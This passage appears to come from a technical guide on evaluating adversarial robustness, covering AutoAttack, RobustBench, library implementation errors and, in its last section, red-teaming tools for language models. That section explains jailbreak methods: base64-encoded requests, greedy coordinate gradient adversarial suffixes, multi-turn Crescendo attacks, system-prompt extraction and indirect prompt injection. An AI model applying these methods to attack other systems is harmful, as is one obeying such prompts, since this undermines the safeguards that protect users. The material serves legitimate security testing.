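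The earlier one-feature example shows why this helps. The model's score was $z(x)=10(x-0.3)^2-0.05$, the original input was 0.4 and the budget was 0.2, and FGSM jumped over the region where the model is wrong. Steps of $2\epsilon=0.4$ do no better at first, bouncing between 0.2 and 0.6. After one halving, the attack alternates between 0.4 and 0.2. After a second halving, it steps from 0.4 to 0.3, where the score is negative and the attack succeeds. (The real algorithm also carries over a quarter of each movement into the next step, and on this example it would succeed sooner.)

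Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It lost mainly on models with gradient masking, where very large steps happened to work best. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy of 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the most successful version of PGD. Changing the loss lowered the average much further, to 48.5%.

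### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The new loss is the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR. If $y$ is the correct class and $Z_{\text{1st}}$ and $Z_{\text{3rd}}$ are the highest and third-highest logits, it is

$$\text{DLR loss}=\frac{\max_{j\neq y}Z_j-Z_y}{Z_{\text{1st}}-Z_{\text{3rd}}}.$$

Suppose the logits are 5 for the correct class and 3 and 1 for the others. The loss is $(3-5)/(5-1)=-0.5$. If the developer multiplies every logit by 100, the model gives the same answers, and the loss is still $-200/400=-0.5$. The same multiplication would make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as defensive distillation does.

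The denominator uses the third-highest logit because, with the second-highest, the loss would be $-1$ for every correctly classified image and would have no useful gradient. The formula therefore needs at least three classes, and the targeted version in AutoAttack needs four, so neither works on a two-class spam filter.

Switching the loss in Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from 79.7% to 41.2%. The network's ordinary accuracy was 81.3%, so it looked almost perfectly robust when tested with cross-entropy alone. Croce and Hein also attacked this network using ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, and found that dividing the logits by a constant first made the attack much more effective.

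### The 2020 re-evaluation of published defences

The 49 models came from papers whose robustness claims had passed peer review at leading conferences. All but one had a lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their papers reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The worst result was for a handwritten-digit classifier, whose robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

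The one exception was a model that scored 0.03 points higher under AutoAttack than in its published evaluation. Its developers had tested it unusually thoroughly, using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradients per image.

Croce and Hein also tested six models that use randomness, three of them at two budgets. Where the randomness had a real effect, they averaged each gradient over 20 draws. All nine results were lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

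Adversarial training again performed well. Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell three points to 44.04%, ahead of several newer defences that had been reported to beat it. The study is persuasive because nobody adapted AutoAttack to any of the 49 models. The original researchers could have found most of these errors by running a standard program, had one existed.

### RobustBench

RobustBench applies the same test to new models as they appear and ranks them by the results. It has separate leaderboards for different threat models, each with a fixed data set, norm and budget. The $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has an $\ell_2$ leaderboard with a budget of 0.5. In all of these, the attacker knows the whole model. Other leaderboards have no attacker and measure average accuracy on images with common corruptions such as fog.

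Developers who enter a model must have a public paper and share the trained weights with the organisers, who then run AutoAttack themselves. The weights need not be public. The organisers may temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark it as unverified.

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence because standard attacks can't reliably measure their robustness: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that use randomness, and those that solve an optimisation problem for every input. This rules out many of the countermeasures in ART. Feature squeezing and thermometer encoding have zero gradients, total variance minimisation is random, and DefenseGAN searches for a matching image for each input. Randomized smoothing is also excluded because it is random, even though it comes with a proof of robustness.

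AutoAttack also warns the user when its result looks doubtful. The warning appears if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the three gradient attacks have finished, which means the gradients are probably misleading and an adaptive attack should be tried. The organisers added this warning after testing the network that passes on only the largest activations. The original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% for that network. AutoAttack found 18.5%, and running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered that to 7.4%.

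Anyone may submit a stronger attack on a model listed on RobustBench. The leaderboard then shows the model's AutoAttack score beside its lowest known score and ranks the model by the lower one. As of April 2026, the best model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the $\ell_\infty$ norm had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. The best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard was 42.66%.

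The organisers also offer many of the ranked models for download, which helps people who develop attacks. Many of these researchers used to test new attacks on the same two defended networks, and by 2021 the best attacks on Madry and colleagues' network differed by only a few hundredths of a point. A larger collection makes it easier to see whether a new attack is better in general or only on those two networks.

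### What a frozen test gains and loses

The main benefit of keeping the attacks fixed is that scores from different years are comparable. On the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, robust accuracy rose from 44.04% for Madry and colleagues' 2018 network to 59.53% for a 2019 model, 65.87% for a 2020 model and 73.71% for a 2024 model. Without a common test, nobody could tell how much of that increase came from better models and how much from weaker attacks.

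A fixed test can also reward something other than robustness. Four entries on the two leaderboards add a component to a model that is also listed, so the effect of the addition is easy to see by comparing scores. One addition, MeanSparse, flattens small variations in a trained network's internal features. The other is a type of layer called a neural ODE.

| Addition | Data | Without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, lowest known |
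|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every addition makes the model more robust as measured by AutoAttack, but slightly less robust under the strongest known attack. These results don't show that the inventors deliberately tuned their models to AutoAttack, but a researcher who tries many ideas and keeps whichever raises the score will end up with some that make AutoAttack fail more often without making the model more robust.

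Fairly simple attacks corrected these scores. For MeanSparse, the attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA, the smooth approximation described in the previous section. For the neural ODE, it was enough to attack the original network and test the modified one on the resulting images. AutoAttack's warning isn't a reliable substitute for such attacks, since the leaderboard doesn't mark the MeanSparse results as potentially unreliable.

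Readers can miss the corrections too. Bunzel (2026) ranks models by their AutoAttack scores in *VanillaBench*, and so names a MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%. He also measures how much accuracy models lose in becoming robust, which the leaderboard leaves out. On CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, robust models classify ordinary images 7.6 points less accurately, on average, than undefended models with the same or a similar architecture.

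The designers of these tests anticipated some of the criticism. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence but say it isn't the ultimate attack. Croce and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks take too long to use on every model, and that a standard test is accurate enough if the benchmark excludes the defences most likely to distort its results. They invite adaptive attacks on the models they do list, partly to discourage researchers from tailoring defences to AutoAttack. They promise to replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beats it on many models with a similar amount of computation.

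A fixed set of attacks measures the robustness of ordinary adversarially trained models well. MALT, an attack from 2024, lowered the scores of two leading CIFAR-100 models by only 0.01 and 0.06 points. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks and found Auto-PGD among the four that consistently did best, although the version in ART performed far worse than the original. A fixed set is less reliable for models with unusual components, where AutoAttack was wrong by two to seven points in the table above. A developer who adds such a component should at least test the model on the images that fool it without the component.

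The leaderboard may be going out of date faster than the attacks. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, none of them published after 2024.

### Other measures in ART

A score at one budget is a poor guide to scores at other budgets. Suppose one model keeps 80% accuracy at a budget of 2/255 and 20% at 8/255, while another keeps 60% and 40%. Which is more robust depends on how large a perturbation the attacker can make. A security curve plots robust accuracy against the budget, so no single budget has to be chosen. Cinà and colleagues call it a robustness evaluation curve and use the area under it to compare attacks on the same model, since a stronger attack makes the curve fall faster. The area is a poor way to compare models, because the curve starts higher for a model with higher ordinary accuracy.

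ART's `SecurityCurve` class runs PGD at each budget, so every point on the curve is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so if the curve ever rises, the attack has failed somewhere. The class also runs the unlimited-budget test described earlier and reports possible gradient masking if the model still does better than guessing.

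**Empirical robustness** is the average size of the changes that fooled the model, each divided by the size of the original image. Nicolae and colleagues define it over successful attacks only, so it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. If an attack fools one model on all 100 test images and another on only ten, with changes of 1% in both cases, both models score 0.01. If the attack never succeeds, ART returns 0, which makes the model look extremely fragile. Developers should always report the attack's success rate next to this number.

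**CLEVER** estimates how far an input is from the nearest class boundary without running an attack. If the model's answer is $c$, no change smaller than

$$\min_{j\neq c}\;\frac{Z_c(x)-Z_j(x)}{\max_{x'}\lVert\nabla Z_c(x')-\nabla Z_j(x')\rVert_q}$$

can alter the answer, provided the change stays inside the region over which the maximum is taken. The numerator is the lead that the attacker has to overcome, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which the lead can shrink. The norm in the denominator is the counterpart of the one that limits the attacker: $\ell_2$ for an $\ell_2$ budget and $\ell_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

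For the spam filter, whose gradient is the same everywhere, the formula gives the same $\ell_2$ distance as DeepFool, 0.107. A neural network's gradient varies, and it is impossible to check every point for the maximum. CLEVER therefore samples points in batches, records the largest gradient in each, and estimates the overall maximum using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. With 100 batches of 500 points, this takes 50,000 gradients for one image and target class.

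The formula gives a guaranteed lower bound, but CLEVER's estimate of it is not guaranteed, because the samples can miss the steepest point. Gradient masking makes this problem much worse. In the version of the spam filter that rounds each feature to one decimal, a change of 0.051 to each feature makes the filter misclassify. But the gradient is zero at practically every sampled point, so CLEVER's estimate puts the boundary at least as far away as the edge of the search region.

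**The GREAT Score** needs neither attacks nor gradients. A generative model produces new images that resemble the training data, and the classifier makes one prediction for each. If $F_i$ is the probability that it assigns to class $i$, the score for an image with correct label $y$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\Big(F_y(x)-\max_{i\neq y}F_i(x),\;0\Big),$$

and the model's score is the average over all the generated images. A wrong answer counts as 0 and a fully confident right answer as about 1.25. Since each image takes only one prediction, a developer can score a model in a small fraction of the time that AutoAttack needs.

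The average is presented as the size of an $\ell_2$ change that the model provably withstands. That is hard to accept for a classifier whose probabilities haven't been calibrated. The spam message, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, scores 0.25, more than twice its true distance from the boundary. Multiplying the filter's logits by 10 raises the score to 1.21 without moving the boundary. It also raises the score of every other message that the filter classifies correctly, so the average goes up too. The method has a calibrated version, which adjusts the scale of the outputs before comparing models. Even then, the score is more useful for quickly ranking similar models than as a guarantee for any one of them.

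## Whether libraries implement the same attack equally well

A robustness score depends on the code that ran the attack as well as on the attack's design. Most libraries have their own version of PGD or of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which may not work as well as the original. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AttackBench* by running 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks under the same conditions. The implementations came from ART, Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks, DeepRobust, Adversarial Library (AdvLib) and, where possible, the attacks' inventors.

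### How AttackBench scores an attack

The researchers attacked nine image classifiers. Five were CIFAR-10 models: an undefended network, one with a certified defence, two adversarially trained networks, and one that passes on only the largest activations in each layer. The other four were ImageNet models, three of them adversarially trained. The researchers used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 images from ImageNet. To save time, they left out some of the weaker implementations on ImageNet.

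Each attack could make up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both predictions (forward passes) and gradient computations (backward passes). An attack that needed one of each per step could therefore take 1,000 steps. Code around the model counted the passes and, once an image reached the limit, returned the correct label and a gradient of zero so that the attack couldn't make further progress.

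PGD and Auto-PGD need a fixed budget, so AttackBench searches for the smallest successful change by running them at up to ten budgets per image. It halves the budget after a success and doubles it after a failure, then narrows the range by binary search.

The result is a security curve for every attack and model. Let $R_a(\epsilon)$ be the model's robust accuracy under attack $a$, and $R_*(\epsilon)$ its robust accuracy when each image gets the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. If $\epsilon_0$ is the budget at which $R_*$ reaches zero, the attack's optimality is

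$$1-\frac{\int_0^{\epsilon_0}\big(R_a(\epsilon)-R_*(\epsilon)\big)\,d\epsilon}{\int_0^{\epsilon_0}\big(R(0)-R_*(\epsilon)\big)\,d\epsilon}.$$

For example, suppose the smallest known changes for three images are 1, 2 and 4, and an attack finds changes of 1.5, 3 and 4. It overshoots by a total of 1.5. An attack that found nothing below 4 would overshoot by $3+2+0=5$, so the optimality is $1-1.5/5=70\%$. AttackBench averages the optimality over all models for a data set and ranks attacks by the result, called global optimality.

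The score compares each attack only with the others in the benchmark, so if all of them miss a small change, none loses points for it. The team's members also wrote AdvLib and two of the top-ranked attacks, so they had a stake in the ranking. But every attack ran under the same limits, and the code is public.

The simplest attack works equally well in every library, but the more complicated ones don't. This table shows the results on one of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

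| Attack | Norm | Highest optimality | Lowest optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | $\ell_\infty$ | 60.3%, all five libraries | 60.3% |
| PGD | $\ell_\infty$ | 97.9%, DeepRobust | 94.6%, Foolbox |
| Carlini and Wagner | $\ell_2$ | 95.5%, CleverHans | 68.8%, ART |
| Fast Minimum-Norm | $\ell_2$ | 96.4%, original and AdvLib | 48.0%, Foolbox |
| Auto-PGD | $\ell_1$ | 97%, original | 3%, ART |

A library's reputation is therefore a poor guide to how well it implements any one attack. Foolbox's version of Fast Minimum-Norm is as good as the original under the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, and only its $\ell_2$ version is weak. ART's version of Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled this network on just 61% of the images, even with no limit on the size of the change to the image, while Foolbox's fooled it on all of them. ART's version made about three backward passes for every forward pass and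 so ran out of passes sooner, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Why ART's Auto-PGD scored so low

Auto-PGD shows the largest gap. These are its average scores on the five CIFAR-10 models.

| Norm | Original code | AdvLib | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 91% | 81% | 26% |
| $\ell_2$ | 93% | 91% | 72% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 98% | 96% | 77% |

Cinà and colleagues attribute the $\ell_1$ gap to one default setting. ART starts the attack from five random points, and the other two versions start it from one. The extra starts use up the allowed passes sooner, although more starts normally make an attack stronger. With ten budgets and 2,000 passes, each budget gets about 100 steps. Running 100 steps takes 200 passes from one start and 1,000 from five, so ART's search can end after two budgets. The $\ell_1$ search begins at a budget of 10. If the attack succeeds at 10 and 5 and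 then runs out of passes, its result is 5, even if a change of 2 would have been enough.

The success rates fit this explanation. With no limit on the size of the change, ART's $\ell_1$ attack fooled the models on 94% to 100% of the images, so it was finding adversarial examples, but with larger changes than necessary.

The number of starts is probably not the only cause, though. ART's version averaged 822 forward and 354 backward passes per image, compared with 775 and 755 for the original, so it computed fewer than half as many gradients. The original code was also a version of Auto-PGD for the $\ell_1$ norm, which its inventors published in 2021.

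The 26% therefore describes ART's defaults in a search with a limited number of passes. If a developer runs ART's Auto-PGD at one budget with no limit on passes, the five starts don't weaken the attack. The extra starts take more time and can only help, although *Less is more*, a study of AutoAttack's components, reports that the benefit may vary with the model's architecture. For a search for the smallest change, `nb_random_init=1` is the better setting. Cinà and colleagues don't name the version of ART they tested, so the default in the installed version may differ.

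On ImageNet, however, the original Auto-PGD code did badly, scoring 39% under the $\ell_\infty$ norm against 97% for AdvLib's version. The researchers point out that the original used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib uses the difference-of-logits ratio by default. This difference may not fully explain the gap, because the two versions scored within two points of each other on CIFAR-10.

*Evaluating the Evaluators*, which Cinà and colleagues presented in June 2025, summarises these results without new experiments. It wrongly credits AdvLib with the original code's 90.9%. It mainly adds an argument about regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, and a certificate based on a weak version of an attack could be worthless. The researchers advise developers to audit an attack's code before relying on it.

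### Errors in library code

Cinà and colleagues announce five programming errors and describe three, all of which cause crashes:

- The original code for the Brendel and Bethge attack crashes unless the model misclassifies every image in the batch after the attack's first stage.
- Torchattacks' DeepFool crashes on a batch that contains a label equal to the number of classes, which can happen if the developer numbers the classes from 1 instead of 0.
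- Foolbox's Fast Minimum-Norm attack can crash under the $\ell_0$ norm when it projects the change back into the permitted range.

A crash that stops the test is harmless, but developers often write long test scripts that catch errors and move on to the next batch. If such a script keeps the original images when an attack crashes, it will count the model as robust on every one of those images that the model classifies correctly.

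The benchmark's detailed results contain two worse cases. In batches of 128 images, Torchattacks' Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on any of the five CIFAR-10 models, so it attacked nothing, and its "success rate" was the share of images that each model already got wrong. With one image per batch, the same code scored 98.5%, among the best results in the benchmark. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, Torchattacks' version of FAB used nearly all its allowed passes on the undefended network but didn't raise the error rate above the usual 5%, whereas the original FAB raised it to 94%. In both cases, a developer would conclude that the model had withstood every attack.

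The optimality scores don't show this. Torchattacks' Auto-PGD is listed at 66% on the undefended network under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, although by definition an attack that does nothing should score zero. Readers should also look at the success rate and the number of passes.

A more widespread error affects PGD itself. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that PGD returned the last point it reached, even when only an earlier point had fooled the model. The error was in all four of the most popular libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6.

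The earlier one-feature model shows how this can happen. Its score was $z(x)=10(x-0.3)^2-0.05$, where a negative score meant a mistake, and the original input was 0.4. With a step size of 0.15, PGD moves to 0.25, where the score is $-0.025$ and the attack has succeeded. The gradient there points the other way, so the next step returns to 0.4. After ten steps the attack has reached 0.25 five times, but it returns 0.4 and the test records the input as robust, whereas after nine steps it would have returned 0.25 and the test would have recorded a success.

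AttackBench itself saves the best point to avoid this problem, so its scores can make a library look better than it is in ordinary use. In 2025, Cinà and colleagues still described saving the best point as an improvement over many existing libraries.

### Six signs of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues also describe six ways a gradient attack can fail for technical reasons, each with a sign that a program can check for.

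| Problem | Sign | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | the gradient is zero or can't be computed | replace the faulty step with a smooth approximation (BPDA) |
| Noisy gradient | the loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | average over many random points |
| Wrong point returned | an earlier point fools the model but the last doesn't | return the best point |
| Attack stopped too early | the loss was still improving in the last ten steps | take more steps or larger ones |
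| Attack ignores part of the defence | the result fools the substitute model but not the real one | include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Attack is stuck | it fails even with an unlimited budget | change the loss |

To measure noise, the program computes the loss $L_0$ at the image and the losses $L_1,\dots,L_{100}$ at random points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001. The measure is the average relative difference, capped at 1:

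$$V=\min\Big(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\;1\Big).$$

$V$ averaged 0.41 for the network that passes on only the largest activations and was 1 for a defence that transforms images at random. It stayed below 0.04 for all other models, so the exact threshold matters little.

For the early-stopping sign, the program tracks the best loss and computes the share of the total improvement that came in the last ten steps. If the loss rose from 0.5 to 2.0 during the run and 0.03 of that rise came in the last ten steps, the share is $0.03/1.5=2\%$. This exceeds the 1% threshold, so the attack needs more steps.

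The order of the checks saves time. The developer tests ten images for missing or noisy gradients before running the attack, because either problem would make a full run useless. After the run, the program checks whether the attack returned the wrong point, stopped too early or ignored part of the defence. The unlimited-budget test comes last, again on ten images, and only if the attack still fails for no apparent reason.

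Pintor and colleagues tried this on seven defences, using 100 test images for each. They repeated the flawed attack from each defence's original evaluation, then repaired it.

| Defence | Main fault in the attack | Accuracy before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | gradient of zero | 95% | 1% |
| Largest activations only | noisy gradient | 67% | 9% |
| Random transformations | noisy gradient | 32% | 0% |
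| Ensemble of diverse networks | only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector based on local changes in the model's answers | gradient too small to move the image | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with an added output layer | attack ignored the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | gradient too small, attack stuck | 75% | 3% |

Researchers already knew the first six evaluations were wrong, so these cases show only that the signs would have revealed the mistakes. Deep neural rejection, which several of the same researchers had published in 2020, is stronger evidence because nobody had broken it before.

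Auto-PGD would have exposed some of these faults without any repairs, but the result depended heavily on the loss, so running it with both cross-entropy and the difference-of-logits ratio is safer than choosing one. Against the detector in the fifth row, it left 3% accuracy with cross-entropy and 68% with the ratio. Against defensive distillation, it left 99% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0% with the ratio.

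The signs can also appear when little is wrong. Pintor and colleagues tested six more robust models, five of them from RobustBench, and the unlimited-budget attack failed on at least two of the ten images for each model. They call all six evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong for ordinary adversarially trained models, whose scores have hardly fallen under newer attacks. A failure on two images in ten shows that the attack is imperfect, but the score at a small budget may still be nearly right. The researchers also stress that the absence of all six signs doesn't prove that a model is robust, because the signs cover only known problems.

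### Checking an attack run

A developer can test for several of these problems in a few minutes. The code below continues the handwritten-digit example, where pixels range from 0 to 1. It raises the number of steps, tries an unlimited budget, and then repeats the attack in Foolbox.

```python
import foolbox as fb
from art.attacks.evasion import ProjectedGradientDescent

clean = classifier.predict(x_test).argmax(axis=1) == y_test

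def survives(eps, steps):
    attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(
        classifier, eps=eps, eps_step=eps / 10, max_iter=steps, num_random_init=1)
    x_adv = attack.generate(x=x_test)
    return clean & (classifier.predict(x_adv).argmax(axis=1) == y_test)

for steps in (20, 40, 80, 160):
    print(steps, "steps:", survives(0.1, steps).mean())
print("unlimited budget:", survives(1.0, 160).mean())

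fmodel = fb.PyTorchModel(
    model.eval(), bounds=(0, 1),
    preprocessing=dict(mean=[0.1307], std=[0.3081], axis=-3))
images = torch.tensor(x_test, device=fmodel.device)
labels = torch.tensor(y_test, device=fmodel.device).long()
pgd = fb.attacks.LinfPGD(rel_stepsize=0.1, steps=160)
_, _, fooled = pgd(fmodel, images, labels, epsilons=0.1)

in_art = survives(0.1, 160)
in_foolbox = clean & ~fooled.cpu().numpy()
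print("ART:", in_art.mean(), "Foolbox:", in_foolbox.mean())
print("both:", (in_art & in_foolbox).mean())
```

If robust accuracy is still falling between 80 and 160 steps, the attack needs more steps. Robust accuracy should be close to zero when the perturbation budget is unlimited.

The model should classify nearly the same images correctly under either library's attack. Small differences are normal because both attacks start from random points. If the figure for "both" is well below the other two, each library's attack is failing on images that the other's can break, and the lower figure is the one to report. The comparison is only meaningful if the settings match, and the defaults rarely do. Torchattacks, for example, runs Auto-PGD for 10 steps by default, compared with 100 in AutoAttack.

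Cinà and colleagues also offer AttackBench as a pre-release Python package that can run an attack from ART or another library on a PyTorch model. The developer can then compare the result with the package's own version of the attack.

Counting backward passes would have shown immediately that Torchattacks' Auto-PGD wasn't running, because a gradient attack needs at least one. AdvLib's `run_attack` function reports the running time and the number of forward and backward passes, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

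An attack can pass the unlimited-budget test and still be bad at finding small changes. ART's $\ell_1$ Auto-PGD almost passed it on every CIFAR-10 model, yet its optimality was between 3% and 42%. A better test is to run the attack on a linear classifier, where the size of the smallest successful change is known. For the spam filter and message used earlier, that size is about 0.107 under the $\ell_2$ norm and 0.067 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. If an attack returns 0.2 for either, the developer should fix its settings or code before trying it on a neural network.

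## Toolkits for testing language models and agents

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the predicted class is wrong, which anyone with the correct labels can check. A language model in a bank's customer chat is harder to test because the attacker can type anything, the bank may rent the model from a company that keeps the weights secret, and the failure is an answer or a money transfer the bank did not want.

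If the attacker can type anything, there is no harmless original to stay close to, so no epsilon limits the attack. Toolkits for language models therefore report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy within a budget. This rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed according to a judge, the component that reads the model's reply and decides whether the attack worked.

This rate depends heavily on the prompts and the judge. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran four tools on the same four models. These are the success rates that the tools reported for jailbreaks:

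| Tool | Command R | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

The models and tools are now old, but the results still show how much a success rate depends on the tool. GPT-4o looks fragile when tested with garak and CyberSecEval but fairly safe with the other two. The tools also rank the models differently, and Command R is the weakest model in garak's results but the second strongest in PyRIT's. A success rate is therefore of little use for judging a model without the name and version of the tool.

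The judge also needs a policy to apply. Derczynski and colleagues point out that identifying an attack requires knowing what the application's builder intended. For example, details about lethal doses of a medicine may be a correct answer from a hospital's assistant but a failure from a homework helper.

### One run of garak

garak is the closest of these tools to the evasion module of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), since it collects known attacks and runs them on whatever model the developer names. In the version of late 2024, this command tested a small open model (option names may differ in newer releases):

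```
python -m garak --model_type huggingface --model_name gpt2 --probes encoding
```

The first two options specify the wrapper, which garak calls a generator. A generator can be anything that takes text and returns text, including a web service or a Python function, so a developer can test a whole chatbot with its filters in place.

The last option chooses a probe, a set of prompts meant to provoke one kind of failure. The `encoding` probe rewrites requests in codes such as base64, in case the model's safety training covered only plain language. Other probes use role play, prompt the model to repeat its training data, or ask for code that depends on software packages that don't exist. An attacker could publish malware under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. Optional components called buffs vary the prompts by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language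 and back.

According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, each probe lists suitable judges, and a part called the harness passes them the model's replies. Because the model's answers vary, it answers every prompt ten times by default, so a probe with 84 prompts produces 840 replies.

garak calls its judges detectors. Some look for keywords, such as a phrase with which the model announces that it has dropped its restrictions. The judge for invented packages looks each name up in the public package index. For toxic language and misleading claims, garak uses trained classifiers.

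At the end of a run, garak prints a line for each combination of probe and judge, with the number of replies and the number the judge accepted. A single flagged reply is enough for the label FAIL. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it will flag about eight of the 840, so even a perfect model will almost certainly fail. The share of replies flagged is more informative than the label, and the hit log is the most informative because it contains every flagged reply with its prompt.

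An attack's measured success rate also depends on whether you count replies or prompts. If a model gives a forbidden answer 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, the success rate is 5% per reply, but about 40% of prompts will work at least once in ten tries. The per-prompt rate is more relevant when an attacker can retry.

garak also writes a summary in HTML that groups the probes by a published list of risks, such as the OWASP Top 10 for language models. Derczynski and colleagues warn that a different grouping gives different headline results, so two reports on the same run can seem to disagree.

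Two dummy models help check the setup, one that always returns an empty reply and one that repeats the prompt. If a keyword judge flags the repeated prompts, it is matching the attacker's words, and it may also flag a real model that quotes the request while refusing it.

Most of garak's probes send fixed prompts, which a model's developer can train against. So garak also has a probe that uses a second language model to attack the model being tested and react to its replies. In late 2024 NVIDIA still described this probe as a prototype. The attacking model was a small fine-tuned GPT-2 that could only try to provoke toxic language.

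### Gradient attacks on text

A developer who has the model's weights can use them to compute an attack instead of writing one by hand. The best-known method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It adds a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a request and changes them one at a time until the model is likely to comply.

The loss can't directly measure how harmful the answer is, so GCG uses a substitute. If $u$ is the request, $s$ the added string and $t$ the opening words of a compliant answer, the attack tries to minimise

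$$L(s)=-\log p(t\mid u,s).$$

A model that has begun to comply usually continues, which is why the opening is often enough.

As with the text attacks described earlier, a word can't move a small distance along a gradient. GCG gets around this by writing each position as a list of zeros, one for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that is there. The loss has a gradient with respect to this list. Let $g_{i,v}$ be its entry for token $v$ at position $i$. Replacing the present token $s_i$ with $v$ should change the loss by about

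$$g_{i,v}-g_{i,s_i}.$$

If the two entries are $-0.5$ and $0.3$, the estimated drop in loss is 0.8. But swapping a whole token is a large change, so the true loss may not fall at all. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist. It picks a few hundred swaps at random from the shortlist, computes the true loss for each, and keeps the best.

A string of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. The attack tests 512 of them per step, less than 0.1%, and uses the gradient to choose swaps that are likely to help. Over 500 steps, it still has to compute the loss about 256,000 times, which is far more computation than projected gradient descent needs for an image.

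Intel's LLMart is a toolkit for this kind of search. It works with PyTorch and with models from Hugging Face, the main public collection of open models, and it can split the candidates across several GPUs. garak also includes GCG, with ready-made strings and a way to compute new ones.

The length of the added string limits the attack somewhat as an epsilon does, so a developer can compare two versions of a model at the same settings, such as 20 tokens and 500 steps. To test a model behind a web service, the tester has to compute the string on an open model and then try it on the service. Derczynski and colleagues call these attacks highly transferable, but a string may fail on the service only because the two models differ. Even on the open model, the tester needs a judge to decide whether the string worked, because a model can begin with the compliant words and then refuse.

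### A conversation in PyRIT

Many jailbreaks need several messages. The attacker might start with an innocent question and ask for slightly more each time, so that no single message looks like the forbidden request. Microsoft's PyRIT framework automates such conversations.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a company's assistant will reveal the confidential instructions that its developer gave it. Microsoft divides the work into an attack context, which holds the objective and any earlier messages, and an attack strategy, which runs the conversation. The run then repeats this cycle:

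1. An attacker model, usually a second language model, reads the objective and the conversation so far and writes the next message.
2. Converters change the message, for example by translating it, rephrasing it or turning it into an image or a Word document. The tester can stack several.
3. PyRIT sends the result to the target, the assistant under test.
4. A scorer, PyRIT's name for a judge, decides whether the reply meets the objective.
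5. If it doesn't, the attacker model gets the reply and the scorer's feedback and tries again, until it succeeds or reaches the limit on turns.

PyRIT's memory is a database that stores every message and score. The attack relies on it during the run because the next message depends on the previous ones, and testers can search it afterwards.

The Crescendo strategy escalates gradually in a single conversation. Tree of Attacks follows several lines of attack at once and drops those that seem unpromising, which finds more vulnerabilities but requires more model calls. Even a single ten-turn conversation takes about 30 calls, because the attacker, target and judge models each run once per turn.

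Microsoft compares PyRIT's parts to Lego bricks. A tester can replace the language-model judge with a simple check for a secret phrase, or use a storage account as a target to test indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read later. Testers can also edit the attacker's message and decide the final score themselves, according to Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*.

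PyRIT's flexibility leaves more work to the user. Brokman and colleagues found it the most customisable of the four tools they compared, but thought it required considerable skill in writing instructions for the attacker and the judge. An attacker model with poor instructions produces weak attacks, and the low success rate makes the target look safe.

### Tests written for one application

General test prompts miss failures specific to one application. A pharmacy's chatbot might refuse every request for malware but still show one customer another customer's prescriptions.

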